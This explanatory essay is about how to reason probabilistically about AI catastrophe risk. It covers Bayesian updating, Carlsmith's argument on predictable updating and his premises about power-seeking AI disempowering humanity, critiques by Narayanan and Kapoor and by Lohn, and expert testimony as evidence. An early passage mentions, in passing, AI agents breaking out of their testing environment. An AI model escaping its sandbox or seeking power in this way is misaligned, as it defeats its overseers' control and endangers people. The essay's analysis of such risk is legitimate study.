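| Credence in the claim before the test | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is false | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of the result overall | 83% | 34% |
| Credence in the claim after the test | 33% | 79% |

Both become more confident, but Ben is now close to 80% while Ana has hardly moved. They disagree about one test, though someone who heard only their final numbers might think they disagree about the nature of AI. They could make progress by rerunning the test with a less obvious solution, or with a system whose training didn't reward success in the same way.

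They might also find something in the records that changes the meaning of the result, such as an instruction to use any machine within reach. The computer scientist Judea Pearl criticised Pólya for neglecting such cases. Rain makes grass wet, but someone who sees wet grass and a running sprinkler has no extra reason to think that it rained. Corfield gives an example that doesn't involve causes. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so learning that a number is even makes it more credible that it is divisible by 4. But someone who learns that the number is either 2 or 6 learns both that it is even and that it is not divisible by 4.

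Both examples are consistent with the formula, because in each the person learns more than B alone. The formula also concerns logical implication, which Jaynes carefully distinguished from physical causation. The mistake is to apply one of Pólya's patterns to two statements while ignoring everything else the person knows. Even the direction of a change in plausibility is impersonal only among people who have the same relevant background.

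Oddly, the table also implies that a result gives people less reason to change their views if they expected it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment in July 2026, researchers who had always expected such behaviour should already have allowed for it in their credence, so they had less to revise than researchers who were surprised.

### Expecting to become more worried

An event can alarm even the people who predicted it. In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how many people become much more worried about AI whenever a better model appears. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they expected a model that good, they should have been worried already.

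The constraint comes from the rules of probability:

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B)$$

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have after finding out about B, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So she can't coherently expect to be more worried on average than she is now.

She can still predict the direction in which her credence will probably move, and Carlsmith corrects the common belief that she can't. Someone who opens the newspaper 99% sure that a candidate won an election should be 99% sure that she will soon become more confident. Her expected credence stays at 99% because the likely small rise to 100% balances the unlikely fall to zero.

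Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence in doom today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and she finds it hard to imagine being frightened of it, so she guesses that she would be at only 20% if it turned out scary smart. This gives a total of 18%. When the model arrives, no more capable than she expected, she jumps to 50%. A clever bettor could exploit her. She would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell a ticket that pays 100 dollars in the event of doom for 30 dollars, because she expects such a ticket to be worth 20. By the time she has to sell, she thinks it is worth 50. (Collecting on the bet would of course be difficult.)

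Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he multiplied the probabilities of several premises and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these figures implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would see only about an 8% chance of catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

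Carlsmith attributes such mistakes to gut feelings that lag behind explicit beliefs. A recruit may know that war is terrible and still be unprepared for the trenches. Carlsmith noticed something similar in himself when he read a paper about 25 artificial characters living together in a simulated town. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

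People shouldn't always adopt in advance the fears they expect to have later. As Carlsmith says, someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she should ignore this. He tends to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. That is reasonable for someone whose fear responds to what the system does, but the rules of probability can't show whether an AI researcher's fear responds in this way or is more like the phobia.

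The averaging rule also limits how far a credence is likely to rise. A person should never think her credence has more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. If someone at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of later being at 10%, those cases alone would contribute 2% to the average, which is more than her current 1%. The limit is very strict for confident sceptics. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, so he should have seen at most a 0.01% chance of ever going above 0.2%. People who are nearly certain of doom face the same limit on how likely they are to become more hopeful.

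Worry can rise steadily and still be coherent within these limits. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, with the example of a passenger on a riverboat. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. She should be 80% sure that she will see no sign, and that her estimate of her risk of death will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe may well become more worried as it approaches. But if she jumps to 50% after seeing only what she expected, one of her estimates was flawed.

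Carlsmith advises people to say "oops" and correct an old number rather than defend it for the sake of consistency. Corfield's point about logical consequences explains why such corrections will often be necessary. A listener can learn from a correction by asking the expert what surprised her. If she can name something she hadn't expected, the change in her estimate may be evidence of new danger. If nothing surprised her, she has corrected her reading of old evidence, or perhaps just become frightened.

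### Long chains of plausible steps

Most arguments for AI catastrophe have several steps. If an argument has seven steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 48%. With ten steps, it is about 35%. A reader who agrees with each step may not notice how far the combined probability has fallen.

Evidence that supports a claim can also fail to support what follows from that claim. Learning that a neighbour's pet has no fur makes it more likely that the pet is a Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat. Every Sphynx is a cat. Both steps are sound, yet the lack of fur makes it less likely that the pet is a cat, because a pet without fur is much more likely to be a fish or a tortoise.

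In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also worries about the concepts in such chains. He thinks many of the early arguments were about an idealised reasoner, or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules. Researchers have since built something quite different with deep learning, and he isn't sure which of the old concerns still apply. He accepts that continued progress would eventually lead to an arbitrarily capable system, and that such a system would be very dangerous. But he doubts that we can infer much from this about systems in the near future, whose dangers may first appear in milder forms.

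He compares this with the argument for replacing all other taxes with a tax on the value of land, which looks sound and has persuaded many people. The argument is that the tax can't distort anyone's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed and its value doesn't depend on what the owner does. But in practice the tax office has to use a measured value, which is slightly different from the value in the argument, and mistakes in measuring it may bring back the inefficiency that the tax was supposed to avoid.

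The usual reply is that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, not just through a single chain of events. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 41%. Nate Soares has also argued that dividing a risk into many steps biases the estimate downwards. Sempere thinks the risk is more like a chain than a set of separate routes, but he would give some weight to both views. He complains that people around him treat Soares's argument as having settled the matter. The same multiplication also weakens any reassuring argument that requires developers to notice the danger in time, know how to fix it, and all agree to wait.

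Sempere estimates the chance of doom at about 10%, and thinks figures of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong. He admits he may be rationalising a feeling of unease, and wants to give the feeling some weight. He suggests that his forecasting group ask how likely it is that a model's concepts are good enough to support its chain of reasoning, and how large the risk would be if they aren't. Suppose an argument leads to a figure of 80%, and a forecaster has 50% confidence in its concepts and would put the risk at 5% without it. Her overall estimate should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. The more she doubts the argument, the closer her estimate should be to 5%, not zero. She needs other grounds for the 5%, because it is her estimate for the case in which the argument fails.

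## Subjective and objective parts of a probability judgement

When a forecaster falls back on 5% because an argument has failed, nobody else is obliged to share that number. But people are obliged to accept other parts of a probability judgement, as the example of a medical test shows.

Suppose one in a hundred women of a patient's age has a certain disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of the women who have it and for 9% of those who don't. If the patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds of having the disease go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. Anyone who accepts the three figures and reaches a different answer has made a mistake. The one in a hundred is a known frequency. The 90% and the 9% are likelihoods, which doctors can check by testing more women. Getting from these figures to the answer is a matter of coherence, which means that a person's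 credences fit together according to the rules of probability.

But the doctor also chose to compare the patient with women of her age. If her mother had the disease, he could have compared her with women who have the same family history. If one in twenty of those women has the disease, the answer becomes 34%. Statisticians call such a comparison group a reference class, and the rules of probability don't determine which one to use. Women in a narrower class are more like the patient, but there are fewer of them to count, and the narrowest class contains only her. The doctor may also have missed a hypothesis, such as a second illness that turns the same test positive. If she has just returned from a region where that illness occurs, her chance of a false alarm is higher than 9%, but a doctor who has never heard of the illness won't allow for it.

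An AI researcher has to make all these choices with hardly any frequency data to constrain them. She and a colleague may agree, as Pólya thought they should, that a finding makes catastrophe more credible, and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten because they started from different priors.

### De Finetti, Jaynes and Good

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that coherence was the only rule everyone's probabilities must follow. For him, a probability was a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets she would accept. Her beliefs were coherent if those bets could not together guarantee her a loss. If she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, she breaks the rule by paying $1.20 for a certain dollar. But she can be 99% sure that the moon will fall down tomorrow without breaking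 it, as long as her other beliefs are consistent with that.

De Finetti answered the main objection to his view by arguing that people with different priors come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence and read it in the same way. After one finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, a person who started at 10% moves to 31%, and a person who started at 90% moves to 97%. After five independent findings of that strength, both are above 99%. This works well for a coin, which people can toss many times, but nobody has five independent findings about human extinction whose likelihoods everyone accepts.

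Jaynes asked for more than coherence. He imagined a robot that reasons from incomplete information and required it to assign the same plausibilities whenever it had the same information. If it knows only that an urn holds ten balls and that three are black, it has no reason to favour any ball and must assign a probability of 3/10 to drawing a black one. Jaynes called this probability subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, which no physical experiment could measure. He also called it objective because it doesn't depend on the hopes, fears or personality of whoever holds it. He had long believed that his views were close to de Finetti's, and was surprised to find that the two men shared little more than a loose philosophy.

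Information rarely determines a probability so neatly. Suppose we know only that a factory cuts cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that a cube's side is under 1 centimetre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/8 if every volume is. Jaynes looked for things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the choice of units, which settles some of these puzzles but doesn't help much with AI. Someone who claims to know nothing could treat catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely and put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If she instead listed extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, she would put it at 67%. Two researchers also seldom have the same information, since some of what each knows is tacit, so Jaynes's requirement hardly ever applies to them.

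The British mathematician I. J. Good, who later wrote an early paper on machines more intelligent than people, wanted exact rules but didn't expect them to supply the starting beliefs. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) begins with comparisons. For example, Good believes more strongly that it will rain tomorrow than that the roof will collapse. He doesn't assume that beliefs come with numbers, or even that a person can compare any two of them. His theory of probability is a fixed method for deriving new comparisons from the ones a person already has. If the results contradict each other, the person has to look for a judgement to give up after mature consideration. Carlsmith did something similar when he noticed that his 5% didn't fit the fear he expected to feel.

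Good doubted that anyone could build a generally applicable theory without subjective judgements. He wanted scientists who report evidence for a hypothesis to say how probable they thought it was before they had that evidence. Omitting this estimate gives only the appearance of objectivity, and readers may come away thinking the hypothesis more probable than the scientist does.

Good's account seems to fit AI risk best, but it lets a person make a poor judgement without ever contradicting themselves. Good's rules would accept both a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 60%, as long as each was consistent. Some philosophers would say that at least one of them is still wrong. Climenhaga, in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that the probability of a claim given some evidence is the degree to which the evidence supports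 it, whatever anyone believes. If so, the two researchers disagree about a fact, though they still have no instrument for measuring it.

### Two people who both say 5%

A credence also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce distinguished the balance, weight and specificity of evidence. Balance is how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its denial, and weight is how much relevant evidence there is. Evidence is specific if it picks out one answer rather than fitting several. Peden (2018) points out that lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" for what Joyce calls balance, while the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence the "weight of argument".

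Suppose an urn contains red and white balls. Rosa has drawn a thousand balls, putting each one back, and 50 were red, so she is 5% confident that the next will be red. Tom has drawn none and also says 5%, because red balls were rare in a few other urns he saw. The two should pay the same for a bet on the next ball. Then they watch ten more draws, and three are red. Rosa has now seen 53 red balls in 1,010 draws and stays at about 5%. If Tom gave his guess about as much weight as 20 draws with one red ball, he is now at 4 in 30, or 13%.

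Ines hasn't drawn any balls either, but she has a reliable note from the man who filled the urn, saying that at most one ball in ten is red. Her evidence is good but unspecific, because it fits 1% red balls as well as 9%. Her estimate of 5% is only the midpoint of the range the note allows.

Someone who says without much thought that the risk from AI is 5% is like Tom. A researcher who arrives at 5% after ten years of work hopes to be like Rosa, and in some respects she is, because she has seen many systems trained and knows how often certain faults appear. But much of her knowledge concerns systems weaker than the ones she fears, and it may fit a safe future about as well as a dangerous one. In that respect she is closer to Ines. A listener can learn more about the basis for her estimate by asking what result would raise it to 10%, and why.

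The difference also matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for more evidence. Tom learned a lot from ten more draws, while Rosa learned almost nothing. Research is likewise more worth funding when a 5% estimate is based on little evidence than when further research would hardly change it.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, published in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), shows how one number can combine different kinds of evidence. He gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates several of them. The premises differ greatly in how much anyone can now observe about them.

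| Premise | Evidence available now |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, strategy and persuasion | A great deal, from tests of successive models and from their costs |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | A great deal, since companies already compete to do so |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building attractive ones that do | Some, from experiments on current systems |
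| Some of the systems in use will seek power on a large and damaging scale | A little, from incidents with weaker systems |
| This will permanently disempower humanity | Almost none |
| The result will be an existential catastrophe | Almost none, and the answer depends largely on what people value |

Even the evidence on the first premise is easy to misread. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that published estimates of AI risk largely measure what models can do. Capability is a source of risk, but the likelihood and size of any harm also depend on who uses the system, against what target and by what route.

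Even if Carlsmith had been certain of the first premise, rather than 65% sure, his total would have risen only from 5% to 8%. The fifth premise matters more. Doubling his probability that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity would double the total to 10%, about as large a change as his own later revision, and halving it would reduce the total to 2.5%. Someone could choose either figure without contradicting any experiment, and no amount of data about the first premise would bring the two estimates closer together.

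The fifth premise is also hard to judge because it assumes that the earlier ones have come true. A researcher has to imagine a world in which many people have already deployed dangerous systems that have done great damage. If she thinks instead about today's institutions, which might have stopped this much earlier, her probability will be too low. Touzet and colleagues find that attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

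Some forecasters give each factor a range of values instead of a single one. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The essay's main point is that means mislead when a factor could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Suppose a researcher thinks a factor is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The simple average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small values more influence, is about 9%. In the discussion of the essay, Bates defended the geometric mean as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the simple average. The simple average seems right for a person who is unsure of her own factor, because the probability she assigns has to equal the average of what she would believe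 in each case. Geometric means make more sense for pooling the opinions of different people.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments acting on such estimates, even more detailed ones, though not to academics or companies making them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and if its reason is a probability, someone has to be able to explain the probability. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence before doing anything.

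Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and all of them fail here. One is induction, which relies on past cases. An insurer estimating a driver's risk of an accident can choose among several sets of drivers for comparison, and the choice might change the estimate by a fifth or so, which the insurer can accept. Political events are harder to match with past cases, and human extinction through AI is harder still. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

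Deducing a probability requires a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts, even though no impact has ever caused human extinction. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises, and can estimate the energy that would cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

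That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models. One reason was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by lowering the Earth's temperature to make computers run faster.

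A forecaster's record gives little reason to trust her estimates of remote risks, because she could greatly overstate them and still look excellent for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

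These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, most of which aren't rare. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first method. So we could in principle detect whether a forecaster overstates small risks. But people who forecast AI risks have no track record on a thousand such questions with known answers, and skill at judging the risk of floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

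### Whether policy can do without probabilities

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends such forecasts as useful for policy, alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Forecasts also make people accountable, since they show over time who predicts AI progress well. Hickman has a stake in this because she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. Being right about AI progress doesn't make anyone right about extinction, but it is relevant to the better-observed premises in Carlsmith's table.

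A better reply is that, as Good wrote, a rational choice depends on how much we value each possible consequence and how strongly we believe it will occur. Suppose a safety rule would cost 10 billion dollars and halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government counts as a loss of 100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no official would say so. If it rejects the rule because it doubts the rule would work, it is also making a probability judgement.

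Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is small. That is a good way to choose cheap measures, such as better incident reporting, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones. They also think that some restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk, and this judgement has no better reference class or theory behind it than the forecasts they reject.

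Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no special knowledge makes forecasters' hunches about AI more credible than anyone else's. The example of the neonatal nurses suggests that we shouldn't infer this from a lack of good explanations, though the nurses had seen many infections and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is stronger. People who lose money or freedom because of a policy can fairly refuse to accept "5%, in my judgement" as the reason. But to apply the rule above, an official only has to show that the risk is above 0.02%, not that it is 5%, and she can make that case in public with much less precise evidence.

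### Lohn's three numbers

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wants experts to give more numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine that they have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. They know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so their "Belief" in a star on the next roll is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If they guess that the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

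Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows evidence to support neither side of a question. Lohn illustrates this with a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% supports neither guilt nor innocence, because the jury learns nothing from her if she is unreliable.

Lohn would describe an expert's view of AI catastrophe by its certainty that the catastrophe will happen ($C$), its certainty that it won't ($N$) and its ignorance ($I$), which add up to 1. Belief is $C$, and Plausibility is $C + I$, everything that the evidence against catastrophe doesn't rule out. He converts these to a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

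$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

He applies this to a group of worried forecasters whose estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.25. One person who says 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], because she thinks she knows everything relevant and that it leaves a one in four chance. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because she has hardly any evidence either way. Her Belief in catastrophe is only 0.001, but its Plausibility is 0.997. A minister who heard 25% from both would not know that the second had barely begun her investigation, while the first had nearly finished.

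The same method can change what a disagreement seems to be about. A group of sceptics in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, which is 250 times lower than the worried group's. Yet the sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim they meant this, since nobody asked them. He wants officials to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

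Those are good questions that a minister could already ask, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Lohn suggests that some people who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and the rest unknown. His formula would give them a probability of 0.25 divided by 0.25, or 100%. It also turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 25%, on the assumption that the unknown part resembles the tiny known part. An expert who split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead get about 50%.

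A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. For the expert who knows almost nothing, catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997, but the absence of catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.999. Lohn expects alarmingly large figures to motivate more aggressive policy, but they would be just as large for many other dangers that nobody has studied.

Lohn acknowledges other limits. An expert's view of the strength of the evidence is as subjective as her probability, and analysts have had more practice with probabilities. The rules for combining several experts' judgements sometimes give paradoxical results. Two experts who say 15% and 20% can produce a combined Belief of anything from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on how the analyst fills in the rest of their triplets. He replies that the method should help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and that accuracy isn't the main aim. The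 two questions may be enough to make thinking and discussion clearer, without the triplets.

### A range of credences

A Bayesian can also express ignorance by giving a range, such as 1% to 25%, when she finds the evidence too thin for a single number. She then applies Bayes's rule to every value in the range. If she learns something with a likelihood ratio of 4, the range becomes about 4% to 57%. It has widened in percentage points, even though she has learned something, because the same evidence moves a credence of 25% by more points than a credence of 1%. Five independent findings of that strength would together move the original range to between 91% and nearly 100%.

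A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. The safety rule is worth having at any probability above 0.02%, and her whole range, from 1% to 25%, is above that, so she needn't argue about the values in between. But if a much more expensive measure were worth having only above 10%, which falls inside her range, she would have to choose a number or adopt a further principle, such as being cautious when the stakes are very high.

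Joyce used sets of credences like this to represent evidence that is light or unspecific. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses an objection from the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder, who call the problem inertia. Suppose someone is so ignorant that her range includes every value between 0 and 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 20% to 50%, but it also raises a prior of about 6% to 20%, and a still smaller prior to 6%, so her range still includes every value. More such findings don't change the range either. She can learn only if she rules out some extreme values at the start, and by assumption she has no evidence for doing so. The researcher who says "between 1% and 25%" has avoided the problem, but she had to choose both ends of the range by judgement.

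## Treating an expert's opinion as evidence

A listener can't retrace the judgement behind an AI researcher's range of 1% to 25%, but she may still be able to learn from it. The argument for this is short:

1. The researcher is more likely to voice alarm if the risk is high than if it is low.
2. Whatever is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false is evidence for that claim.
3. So her alarm is evidence that the risk is high.

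Neither premise requires the expert to explain her opinion. Similarly, people leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off because alarms go off more often when there is smoke, not because the alarm gives an explanation. Premise 2 follows from Bayes's rule, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1.

### The listener's calculation

Suppose very capable AI is either hard to control, which would make the chance of catastrophe 50%, or fairly easy to control, which would make it 1%. A listener has a 10% credence that the risk is high in this sense, so her overall chance of catastrophe is 5.9%. Then Nadia, an AI researcher, warns her. The listener thinks Nadia would do this with a probability of 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.4 if it were low, so

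$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.08}{0.44} \approx 18\%$$

Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.9%. The same warning from Oskar would barely change her estimate. He may be as learned and sincere as Nadia, but he would probably warn her either way, with a probability of 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.75 if it were low.

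| | Nadia | Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the risk is high | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a warning if the risk is low | 40% | 75% |
| Listener's credence in a high risk after a warning | 18% | 10.6% |
| Listener's credence in a high risk after no warning | 3.6% | 8.2% |

The last row is easy to forget. If Nadia's warning makes the listener more worried, Nadia's failure to give one has to make her less worried. Someone who counts every warning but ignores the well-informed people who aren't alarmed will become more worried whatever the truth is. (Silence may of course have other causes, such as a confidentiality agreement, and then it is weaker evidence.)

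The listener has to estimate these chances herself, and she may do it badly. But she can't avoid the estimate by ignoring Nadia, because that amounts to assuming Nadia would have warned her whether or not the risk was real.

### Would she have said so anyway?

An expert's alarm may come from her temperament, her friends or her job. Suppose an organisation hires only people who already think AI is dangerous. Its staff will sound worried whether or not they are right, so a listener learns little from hearing that one more of them is worried. A listener also learns little from the reassurance of an executive who would lose a fortune if the public became afraid of AI.

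*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, an essay by a PhD student who works on quantifying these risks, points out that AI safety researchers chose the subject because it worried them, and that working on it may have biased them further. The student would therefore learn little from hearing that one more person at MIRI agrees with Yudkowsky, and would give more weight to the opinion of an expert who has carefully considered the opposing arguments and disagrees with close associates.

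The student also looks for concessions. Looking for them is sensible, because a sceptic has little reason to concede a point unless it seems true to him. The student thinks many sceptics grant much of what the worried side claims, but he infers some of these concessions from text that doesn't state them, and it is easy to infer what one expects.

How the warning reached the listener also matters. Suppose a hundred researchers would each, independently, give a warning with the same probabilities as Nadia. A journalist looking for a worried researcher to quote will almost certainly find one, even if the risk is low. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from his article, although a warning from a researcher picked at random would have doubled their odds.

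A warning is harder to dismiss when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But a sincere person can still be alarmed for reasons that have nothing to do with the actual danger.

Often the listener doesn't know whether an expert is a Nadia or an Oskar. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the reliability of a source as another unknown in the calculation. Suppose the listener thinks an expert is equally likely to be discerning or alarmist. A discerning expert would warn her with a probability of 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.1 if it were low, while an alarmist would warn her with a probability of 0.8 in either case. The average probability of a warning is then 0.85 if the risk is high and 0.45 if it is low. A warning therefore raises her credence in a high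 risk from 10% to about 17%, whereas a warning from someone she knew to be discerning would have raised it to 50%.

The warning makes her more worried about AI, but it also lowers her credence that the expert is discerning from 50% to about 18%. She had thought a high risk unlikely, so she didn't expect a discerning person to warn her. Someone who had started out 90% sure that the risk was high would have come to trust the same expert slightly more, so two people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions about an expert from the same warning.

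A broader objection is that expertise adds nothing. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. If an AI researcher's judgement were no better than chance, premise 1 would be false. If it were better than chance but no better than a novice's, premise 1 could still be true, because a novice's alarm may also depend partly on the facts, but there would be no reason to consult a researcher rather than a novice. The case of the neonatal nurses suggests that such findings don't hold for every field. Whether they hold for AI risk depends on what AI researchers have had a chance to learn from.

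### When the listener knows the reasons

An expert's opinion is worth most to someone who doesn't know her reasons. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Anyone would believe the geologist more readily. But if each then presents an equally good, full technical case, and all the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage with a listener who can follow both cases.

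Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, she should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, the truth affects an expert's belief by way of the evidence and arguments she has met, so

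$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

Someone who hears an expert's conclusion and also understands her whole argument should not count them as separate evidence. Suppose a listener gives Nadia's bare warning a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 31%. She then reads and fully understands the whole argument behind the warning, and judges that it deserves a ratio of 3. She should now update from her original 10%, which takes her to 25%. If she counts both the warning and the argument, she multiplies her odds by 12 and ends up at 57%. If the argument turns out to be worthless, she should return to 10%, however eminent Nadia is.

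That is the ideal case, and Yudkowsky says that in practice nobody can do completely without authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a single step in an argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. A commenter objected that full technical cases are rare, and that a published argument is often only a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a person who tried to check them all would do even worse than one who tried to choose an authority.

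AI risk seems closer to global warming than to the geologist's rocks, and much of what a researcher knows about it is tacit. An argument that nobody can write down can't screen off her opinion, so someone who has read everything she published may still learn something from her conclusion. Bengio, for example, breaks down his 20% estimate, but readers still have to rely on his judgement for the inputs.

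### Judging an expert from outside

All this assumes that a listener can tell a good expert from a bad one even though she can't judge the subject herself. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that her trust must be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He imagines someone in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. If she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, she should stop believing him, even if she knows nothing about cars.

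Goldman suggests five things a novice can look at when two experts disagree: how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what their credentials and reputations are, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that these are the right things to look at but doubts that novices can use them to settle a real dispute.

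A novice who can't assess two experts' arguments may still notice that one rebuts every point while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, though he warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Levy goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to always outshine an expert, unless the expert also debates well. Public debates about AI are therefore probably poor evidence of who knows more. A novice can learn more by checking whether someone who dismisses the risk knows the standard arguments for it, since many of the academics in Field's survey did not.

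Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they would have noticed each other's mistakes. Levy points out that all scientists rely heavily on their colleagues, and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely too heavily.

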